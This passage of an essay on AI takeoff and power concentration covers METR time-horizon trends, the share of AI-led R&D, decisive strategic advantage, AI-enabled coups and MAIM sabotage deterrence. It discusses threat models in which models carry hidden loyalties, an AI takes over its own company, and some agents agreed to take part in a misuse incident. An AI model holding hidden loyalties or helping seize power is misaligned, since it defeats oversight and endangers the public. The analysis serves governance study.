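The simplest objection is that citizens also have votes, which count the same whether or not they have jobs. Few retired people work or serve in the army, yet politicians in many democracies hesitate to cut their pensions. If most people lost their jobs, a majority of voters would have a strong interest in taxing AI companies.

An election result takes effect only if officials count the votes and soldiers and police obey the winner. If machines do this work, the result is only as secure as the control over those machines. Amodei proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, which would partly replace soldiers' ability to refuse orders. The objection is therefore strong as long as institutions work, and voters would benefit from demanding such rules while the government still needs their cooperation.

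#### Owning the capital

People could also live on income from capital. A government could give every citizen shares in AI companies, or hold the shares in a public fund and pay out a dividend. Amodei suggests universal capital accounts in case AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. People could spend some of this income on lawyers, newspapers and election campaigns, which would give them some political power.

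But governments can change who gets the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of it, leaving $1,022 per person, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger payments. A dividend therefore depends on political rights, and people need some other way to defend those rights. Individually owned shares would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, especially if courts remained independent.

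#### Oil states that stayed democratic

Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Researchers disagree about how often oil harms democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and concluded that it does harm democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to cause authoritarian rule.

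Norway had universal suffrage, independent courts and strong trade unions decades before it had oil, so its experience suggests that good institutions can survive a large new source of revenue. It is a mild test of the argument about AI, though, because oil met only some of the government's need for revenue. The government still relies on Norwegians to pay a large part of the country's taxes and to work as teachers, engineers and soldiers.

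Bahrain shows what can happen when rulers rely less on their own people for security. The kingdom has long recruited foreigners into its police and army. When mass protests broke out in 2011, it suppressed them with those forces and with help from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Bahrain's rulers still had to find people willing to suppress the protests, but a government with automated forces would not need to.

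## What separates a plateau from a takeoff

Governments, rivals and citizens have more time to find alternatives to a leading lab if AI improves slowly. In late 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether AI was already speeding up its own development, partly because they measured different things. The main measures are how fast frontier capability grows, how much time passes between set milestones, and how much AI research AI does itself.

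### The growth rate

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for its chance of success at each length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a skilled human two hours.

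Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in METR's November update. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already put growth at about ten times a year, which is the same rate. So the horizon grew very fast in 2026, but its growth doesn't seem to have sped up during the year. The essay also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November.

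The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. The table shows where different doubling times would take them.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work |
| 7 months | About 290 hours, or seven weeks |
| 24 months | 54 hours, or a week and a half |

A reasonable definition of a plateau would be a doubling time of two years or more that lasts at least two years. A doubling time that keeps shrinking would be a sign of takeoff, although even a steady 3.6 months would change a great deal by 2028.

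METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

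A harder problem is that AI capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can show that AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which every step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example from METR's tasks, where those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. A model that improved steadily would therefore pass through that range quickly and appear to accelerate. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is much more regular, so this illusion shouldn't affect the latest models.

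### The time between milestones

People can agree on dates more easily than on units of progress, so it helps to compare how long each generation of models takes to build. Suppose a lab needs six months for its next generation. If each later generation takes 20% less time than the last, the lab finishes five generations in 20 months. If the pace stays constant, it needs 30 months, and if each generation takes 25% longer, it needs 49. But the first two generations would take about 11, 12 or 13.5 months respectively, so after a year an observer could hardly tell which path the lab was on.

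In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the first half of the capability gain takes 15 months and the second half takes three. If a real takeoff followed the same pattern, it would look like ordinary progress for most of its duration.

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached these milestones, so the dates would mean more if outside evaluators confirmed that it had.

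### The share of research done by AI

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers work, which would be 75% of the total (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). At Google, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because Anthropic's measures who leads the work, OpenAI's measures working time and Google's measures any human involvement.

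Automating a large share of research doesn't necessarily speed it up much. If AI did a share p of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast at 26%, four times at 75% and 100 times at 99%, so automating the last few percent matters most.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the speed of progress how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra measures capability by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines growth in effective compute as how much more computing power an earlier team, using the methods of its time, would have needed to match a later model.

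If computing power adds c to yearly growth and better methods add a, the total is a + c. To double the total while c stays the same, methods have to add 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times as much as before, or three times as much if both sources had contributed equally. Cotra assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labor. To triple that progress with no extra computing power, a lab needs nine times the labor.

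Cotra settles on about ten, because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12. Self-reports are weak evidence, and the square-root rule is a guess. Still, the calculation shows why doubling overall progress would imply much greater changes in researchers' daily work.

A takeoff requires AI's help with research to keep growing. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labor, and the resulting research produces still better models. It is unclear whether this loop can accelerate without extra computing power. Davidson thinks the recent speedup rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the loop almost at once, but a shortage could still slow it later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but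 is only moderately more confident that an explosion of progress would follow.

### Fast benchmarks and slow effects

Benchmark scores can rise quickly while the economy barely changes. The capability may exist but diffuse slowly because firms haven't learned to use it. Or the benchmarks may overstate the capability. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs require background knowledge and dealing with other people. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

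*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's benchmark trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, extrapolating the trend gives September's best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam estimates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap was also growing. Slow adoption can't easily explain it, because few people use AI more than the researchers who build it.

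However, the 80% standard is harsh if some of the tasks are impossible. If 15% are, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach it. The internal results look much better against a lower standard. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, although they failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved coding for inference (running trained models).

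Revenue is a poor test of capability. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of eight times a year in 2026. But OpenAI grew three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so combined growth would have sped up just because Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

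Researchers can separate diffusion from capability by keeping the model fixed. If firms get more out of a year-old model, they have learned to use it better. If a new model does work that the old one couldn't do in the same firm, capability has improved.

Economic statistics could show rapid change during a plateau in AI progress and very little during the first months of a takeoff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. In one, progress stalls but existing models still reshape the economy. In another, AI designs its own successors, but elections still take place on schedule and doctors need decades to learn a drug's long-term effects.

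### Technical and imposed plateaus

A plateau can occur because technical progress is hard or because developers or governments impose it. The two cases would lead to different distributions of power.

In a technical plateau, nobody knows how to make models much better. A lab that is seven months ahead loses its lead in about seven months, and then several companies sell equally good models. Open-weight versions follow, and competition pushes prices toward the cost of running them. The main exception is a plateau caused by a shortage of chips or electricity, since a company with more of both could stay ahead.

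In an imposed plateau, at least one developer could go further if allowed. A rule that slows every lab by the same proportion preserves the leader's advantage. If the rule covers only releases, the leader's internal models can keep improving unseen. Everyone will want the power to lift the limit, grant exceptions or choose who uses the restricted models.

Outsiders already learn about internal progress late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on November 5, 16 weeks after the July 15 date of the models it covers. The evaluators agree that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but think the models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor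 of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two.

An imposed plateau can also end more abruptly than a technical one. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months even if research stops. After a 12-month pause, a lab has four times as much computing power, so its research is twice as fast at the same level of capability. By Gan's formula, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months then takes about 11. The pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only five months, unless the rule also limits computing power or stays in force afterward.

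A speed limit can slow progress without producing a plateau. Amodei writes that progress "will still seem fast" under his pacing plan. Suppose a lab finishes a generation every four months and has to wait another three before using it for research. Even if no research took place during the wait, the lab would keep four sevenths of its speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index would then rise by eight points a year instead of 14, still faster than the six points a year before reasoning models. A plateau would require a much stricter rule or a pause, an option The Decoder reported Anthropic wants the world to have.

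### A stall at one lab and a law that rivals ignore

A plateau has to show up in the best model from any lab, because a single lab's large models can stall and then jump. For more than seven months in 2026, Google released no proprietary model larger than its Flash class, its cheaper and faster line. Then in September, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points more than Google's previous large model and level with OpenAI's best, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The jump shrinks to 12 points if we include Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had scored 41. Forecasters can easily mistake such a stall for a lasting one. FutureSearch had expected general availability of Gemini 4 around June 2027, and no earlier than March in its 80% range, but Google made it generally available on October 13, 2026.

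Looking at the best model in one country isn't enough either. If American law stopped development while Chinese labs carried on about seven months behind, the world's frontier would stand still for about seven months and then move again at the Chinese labs' speed. After that, the plateau would continue only in the United States, where the law imposed it. If the Chinese labs also stalled once they caught up, the obstacle would probably be technical, whereas if they passed the American labs, it would show that the law had been holding the leaders back.

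### The evidence in late 2026

The best evidence for a takeoff comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

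The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Other labs may also have sped up less.

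Google's results fit that last explanation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. But in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true, since Google released a stronger model in between. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Google hasn't published a new measurement.

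Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Choosing what to study and recognizing a good result are a large part of research, so people will remain the bottleneck if models don't improve at them.

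Limits on power and chips could slow progress too. The International Energy Agency expects data centers' electricity use to grow about 15% a year, doubling by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency also warns of slow grid connections and shortages of memory and chip packaging. Computing power could quadruple every year, as in Gan's model, only if chips became far more efficient or frontier labs took a rapidly growing share of the electricity. These limits would probably affect the later part of a takeoff more than the next 12 months.

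### Forecasts

Expert forecasts differ by decades. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

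The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the latest dates, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047.

Some of this disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. AI could surpass the best AI researchers years before it can do every office job. The panel also answered in April and May, before the summer in which Amodei says progress became drastically faster. But timing doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Erdil knew about the events of the summer and still expects a long wait.

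### What to watch through 2028

| Observation | Takeoff | Technical plateau | Imposed plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between generations inside the labs | Shrinks | Grows despite full effort | Grows after a rule or pledge |
| Progress per unit of research computing | Rises | Falls | Little change when research is allowed |
| Tasks that need judgment | AI catches up with experts | AI stays behind | Internal models may be far ahead of public ones |
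| Followers that reach the leader's level | Few do, and not for long | They stall there | They stop if the rule binds them, and pass the leader if it doesn't |
| Price of the best capability | High at the frontier | Falls toward running costs | High if few companies may sell it |

Some of these observations could come soon. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. If another developer, such as Google, measured a similar speedup, it would be much harder to attribute the result to how Anthropic scores its models. An AI-designed evaluation that METR wanted to use would be a small but useful sign that AI's judgment was improving too.

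By contrast, if the all-developer speedup of 1.4 fell back to 1, meaning no speedup, while labs kept adding computing power, a technical plateau would become more likely. OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* (2026) update tracks agent use, experiments and the company's own capability index side by side. If agent use and experiments kept rising while the index flattened, AI would be doing more research but producing smaller capability gains.

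To recognize an imposed plateau, the public would also need to know when the labs reached milestones internally and how much computing power they used for research.

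## The politics of a rapid takeoff

Many people who study AI worry that a rapid takeoff would leave one company or government far more powerful than everyone else. Their argument has three premises:

1. A lead of a few months grows into a large gap in capability.
2. A large gap gives the leader a decisive military or economic advantage.
3. Governments, courts and voters can't respond in time.

A decisive advantage, in its strongest sense, is enough superiority to take over the world. A lab or government that had one might still choose not to use it.

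### From a small lead to a large gap

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems did all the research on their own successors. If that made research ten times as fast, a lab would do a decade of work in a year. A lab that started six months before its rival would be ahead by what used to be five years of research.

This calculation assumes that the rival stays six months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, once made a similar assumption and later retracted it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) replied to people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors advancing together so that none could dominate. Even in that case, he put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30% or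 more. He argued that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough in the industrial era, so if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. A lab could build such a lead by using everyone else's published discoveries and keeping its own secret.

Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a lab is 60 ideas ahead and everyone discovers 10 ideas a month, so a rival needs six months to catch up. If progress then becomes ten times as fast and nearly all the new ideas are public, the leader is still about 60 ideas ahead, but the rival needs only 18 days to catch up. If each lab instead relies entirely on its own discoveries, the rival stays six months behind and the gap grows to 600 ideas.

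The first premise therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress stays private. That share would probably rise in a takeoff, because a lab's own AI systems would do most of the research, and less of it would reach competitors through published papers or departing staff. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A secretive lab could thus gain a larger lead in a slow takeoff than an open lab could in a fast one.

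### From a large gap to a decisive advantage

Kokotajlo compared countries across time using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of games. He guessed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, a few modern warships could have sunk a much older fleet. Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian, and no country has fought the world of 30 years before.

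The country with the better designs still has to build them. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but two years after the war it had at most a few dozen bombs. Its monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) credits the political scientist James Fearon with a related point about AI, that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production.

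A simple calculation shows what this does to a lead. If the rival gets an equally good design L months after the leader, then

months with the weapon to itself = L + rival's building time − leader's building time.

If a six-month lead in AI lets one country design a weapon six months before its rival, and both need two years to build it, the leader gets the weapon after two years and has it to itself for six months. If the rival can build it in 18 months, both get it at the same time. China accounts for more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and the United States for about a sixth, so an American lead in AI might not become a lead in weapons.

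Cyberattacks are a more likely source of sudden advantage because they need no factories. But other countries could use their own models to find and repair weaknesses, even if those models were somewhat worse. Whether that would be enough depends on how much easier attack is than defense, which nobody knows for systems much more capable than today's. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate nuclear submarines or make missile defense work, and Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. They add that a government that merely feared losing its deterrent might be quicker to use it in a crisis.

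Countries or labs that are behind could also pool their research. Kokotajlo doubts this would work as well as a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also says a successful coalition would just be another project with a decisive advantage. That is true, but a project that 20 governments control together is much less dangerous to the rest of the world than one a single person controls.

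Economic dominance would take longer. A lab with annual revenue of $80 billion would have to double that revenue more than ten times to match world economic output. Even at one doubling every two months, that would take about 21 months.

But a company might gain power without outproducing or outfighting anyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doesn't expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replies that small groups have often gained control of large ones. He imagines a company using AI to take over the US government through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AI has taken over the company.

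### Software, chips and factories

Who gains from a takeoff depends on what AI is improving. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three possibilities.

| What AI improves | What further progress requires | Who is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | Experiments on existing chips | One lab, or the country it is in |
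| Software and chip designs | Existing chip factories, adapted to new designs | Labs, chip designers and a few manufacturers |
| Software, chip designs and chip production | New factories, machines and power plants | Many industries and countries |

A software explosion could start soonest, because a lab can install a better training method on computers it already has. It would also concentrate power the most, because countries that make chips or chipmaking machines would have little to withhold.

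If AI also had to design better chips, a lab would depend on companies such as TSMC to make them. Those companies and their governments could demand money, computing power or access to the best models in return. A takeoff that included chip production would need even more partners, and countries with strong manufacturing and plenty of energy would do well.

Software improvements may run out before they give anyone a decisive advantage. Davidson and colleagues argue that the other two kinds of explosion could still happen, starting more slowly but eventually becoming very fast. Together, the three sources of progress might increase effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. These estimates are theoretical, and no one has tested them anywhere near that range.

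A takeoff could also move from one kind to the next. A lab might gain a large lead through software, then need other countries' factories to go further. Those countries would have the most leverage at that point, unless the lab's AI had already helped its government coerce them.

### An 18-month takeoff starting in January 2027

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing governments to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. If a century's progress took ten years, a president's four-year term would contain 40 years' worth.

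Suppose an 18-month takeoff begins on January 1, 2027. As in Gan's model, the first half of the gain in capability takes 15 months and the second half takes three.

| Date | Event | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | The new Congress meets | 0 |
| February 1, 2027 | The president's budget for fiscal year 2028 is due | 1 |
| October 1, 2027 | Fiscal year 2028 begins | 9 |
| February 7, 2028 | The president's budget for fiscal year 2029 is due | 13 |
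| April 1, 2028 | AI reaches half of the gain | 15 |
| July 1, 2028 | The takeoff ends | 18 |
| October 1, 2028 | Fiscal year 2029 begins | 21 |
| November 7, 2028 | Americans elect a president and Congress | 22 |
| January 20, 2029 | The next presidential term begins | almost 25 |

No general election for president or Congress would take place during the takeoff. Officials would have drafted the 2028 budget before the takeoff began, and the first budget they drafted during it would take effect three months after it ended. A new treaty might also come too late. The United States and Russia agreed to negotiate the New START nuclear treaty in April 2009, and it entered into force 22 months later. On that schedule, a treaty on AI would take effect in November 2028.

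Outside evaluators would also have trouble keeping up. If a review of the models of April 1, 2028, took 16 weeks to come out, as METR's November review of Anthropic's models did, it would appear after the takeoff was over.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of President Trump declaring a national emergency. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks, and it took effect less than three months after the talks opened. But they had been discussing a test ban for years, so they already knew where they disagreed. A government that had drafted a bill and trained inspectors before a takeoff could act far more quickly than one that started from nothing.

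Presidents and ministers usually respond fastest, as when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. A rapid takeoff could therefore shift power from legislatures to executives even if the government kept the labs under control. An emergency law that expired after 90 days unless Congress renewed it would limit that shift.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, also from 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which AI raises the risk:

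- A head of state or military commander could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- People running an AI project could build hidden loyalties into its models, which other institutions would then put to use without knowing.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its help with strategy, persuasion, weapons or hacking to gain power.

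A plot is much harder to keep secret when it needs many people. Suppose it needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or less than 1%. With only 20 people, it is about 90%. Real conspirators influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a plot with few human participants has fewer people who might stop it.

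Unlike a thousand people, a thousand copies of one AI model tend to make the same choice. If the model was willing to help, nearly every copy might comply. But a model that reliably refused would be a stronger safeguard than an army in which only some soldiers refuse. The Hugging Face incident, in which only some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, suggests that today's models are not that consistent.

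Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs make rules against such uses, enforce those rules with technical measures, and have their models audited for hidden loyalties. They want labs to share their best systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has capabilities nobody else can match. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the labs more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

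These safeguards have drawbacks. Sharing a powerful model with more people creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. An auditor can miss a loyalty that a model's designers have hidden well. The rules also work only if somebody can enforce them against the head of the lab or the head of state, which is hardest when that person controls the AI doing the enforcing. Giving legislators, courts and opposition parties access would help, since they have the strongest reasons to look for abuse.

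The danger could arise without superintelligence or even a takeoff, if armies and ministries automated gradually over 20 years. But a slow change would give citizens several elections in which to object and let officials see mistakes in one agency before others copied them.

### Taking over a lab

A government that feared a lab was becoming too powerful could buy it, put government officials in charge temporarily, or leave the owners in place and decide what the lab may build. The US government took temporary control of the country's railroads in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920.

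American presidents can't seize any company they consider important. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. A court could rule that quickly during an 18-month takeoff, but eight weeks would take up much of its final three months.

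State control would make the lab answer to elected officials and could end the commercial pressure to release models early. The main criticism is that it would combine the best AI with command of the army and police. A private lab and a government can now refuse each other's demands, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. After a government takeover, only the courts, Congress and the lab's own staff could refuse the government's demands, and AI might already have replaced many of the staff.

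### A single national project

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Such a project could bring together the country's best researchers and computers, protect their work better against theft, and end the race between American labs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that year that the United States should build a large lead over China, partly so that it could give up some of that lead to work on safety. Washington could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find three weaknesses in this plan. China might attack before the United States finished building its lead. An American monopoly could help a dictator at home as well as deter one abroad. The plan would also work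 only if the American government cared enough about safety to give up part of its lead, and they doubt that the current administration does.

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They think rivals would treat it as a bid for global control and try to stop it, rather than wait to see how the United States would use the result.

A national project to win a race to superintelligence could start that race. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Washington moved its best researchers into a secret military program, Chinese leaders would have good reason to do the same.

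Time is another difficulty. The original Manhattan Project took almost three years to test a bomb, about twice as long as the takeoff in the example above. Combining several labs would take months of work on security clearances, computer systems and management before the new project did any research. A project founded after the takeoff began might slow American development at first, which some of its supporters would welcome and others would consider a disaster.

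### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country would first spy on its rival's projects. If it saw something alarming, it could warn the rival, sabotage the project secretly, attack it openly with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centers.

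Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats are credible because frontier AI is easy to damage. Its data centers are large and give off a lot of heat, so they are hard to hide underground. Most labs have weak security, and a powerful state could block their supplies of advanced chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to consider sabotage anyway, so they prefer agreed warnings and inspections to improvised attacks.

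Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded. This makes the punishment unusually mild. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state which gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. To put the objection in a formula, let V be the value of success to the state, q the chance that sabotage stops the project and C any further harm from the attack. If giving up is worth nothing, the threat deters the state only when

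qC > (1 − q)V.

With an 80% chance of sabotage, the further harm, C, would have to exceed a quarter of the value of success for the state to do better by stopping. If the state lost only its project in an attack, C would be zero and the state would do better by continuing, unless sabotage was certain or the project was too expensive to risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would show others how dangerous it was. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also expect deterrence to slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. But they warn that better protection could eventually make cyberattacks and secret sabotage impossible. Rivals would then have to choose between missile strikes, which would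 risk a war, and doing nothing.

The threat also needs a threshold that both sides can recognize. Hendrycks and Khoja would set it at fully autonomous AI research, rather than research people do with AI's help. A rival would find that hard to see from outside, since even Anthropic needs its own models' ratings to estimate how much of its research Claude leads. If AI's share rose from 26% to 60% and then 95%, governments could easily disagree about when sabotage became justified. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some ambiguity can be useful. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no country has tested that limit.

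David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that the final stage could last only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Both could be right about a takeoff like the example above. A foreign government would have plenty of time in total, but it might have to decide in the last three months, with poor information, whether to attack.

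Some doubt that governments would take the threat seriously enough to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that AI deterrence isn't like nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, countries have less need to sabotage each other's AI projects and are less likely to try. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over another's apparently harmless research, but easier if that research had visibly become an intelligence explosion.

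Openness about AI research could reduce the temptation to attack. Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and others in which the United States and China show each other far more of their AI research to delay superintelligence. Fudenberg and Koh note that the plan, like MAIM, would also use the threat of attacks on data centers to keep both sides cooperating.

A leading country could also try to reassure others by committing to restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave. But current training methods don't always make a model follow its instructions. Researchers also haven't yet solved the technical problem of how one country can check another's claims about its AI, so foreign governments would have to trust what the leading country told them.

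## Governing a long plateau

A ten-year plateau starting in January 2027 would span three presidential and five congressional elections. Governments would have time to try a law, see what it did and replace it. They would also have to keep paying for protection against dangers that might never arrive. Frontier progress in late 2026 was far too fast to count as a plateau, but a shortage of power or chips, a run of failed research ideas or a shared rule could still cause one.

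### AI as a normal technology

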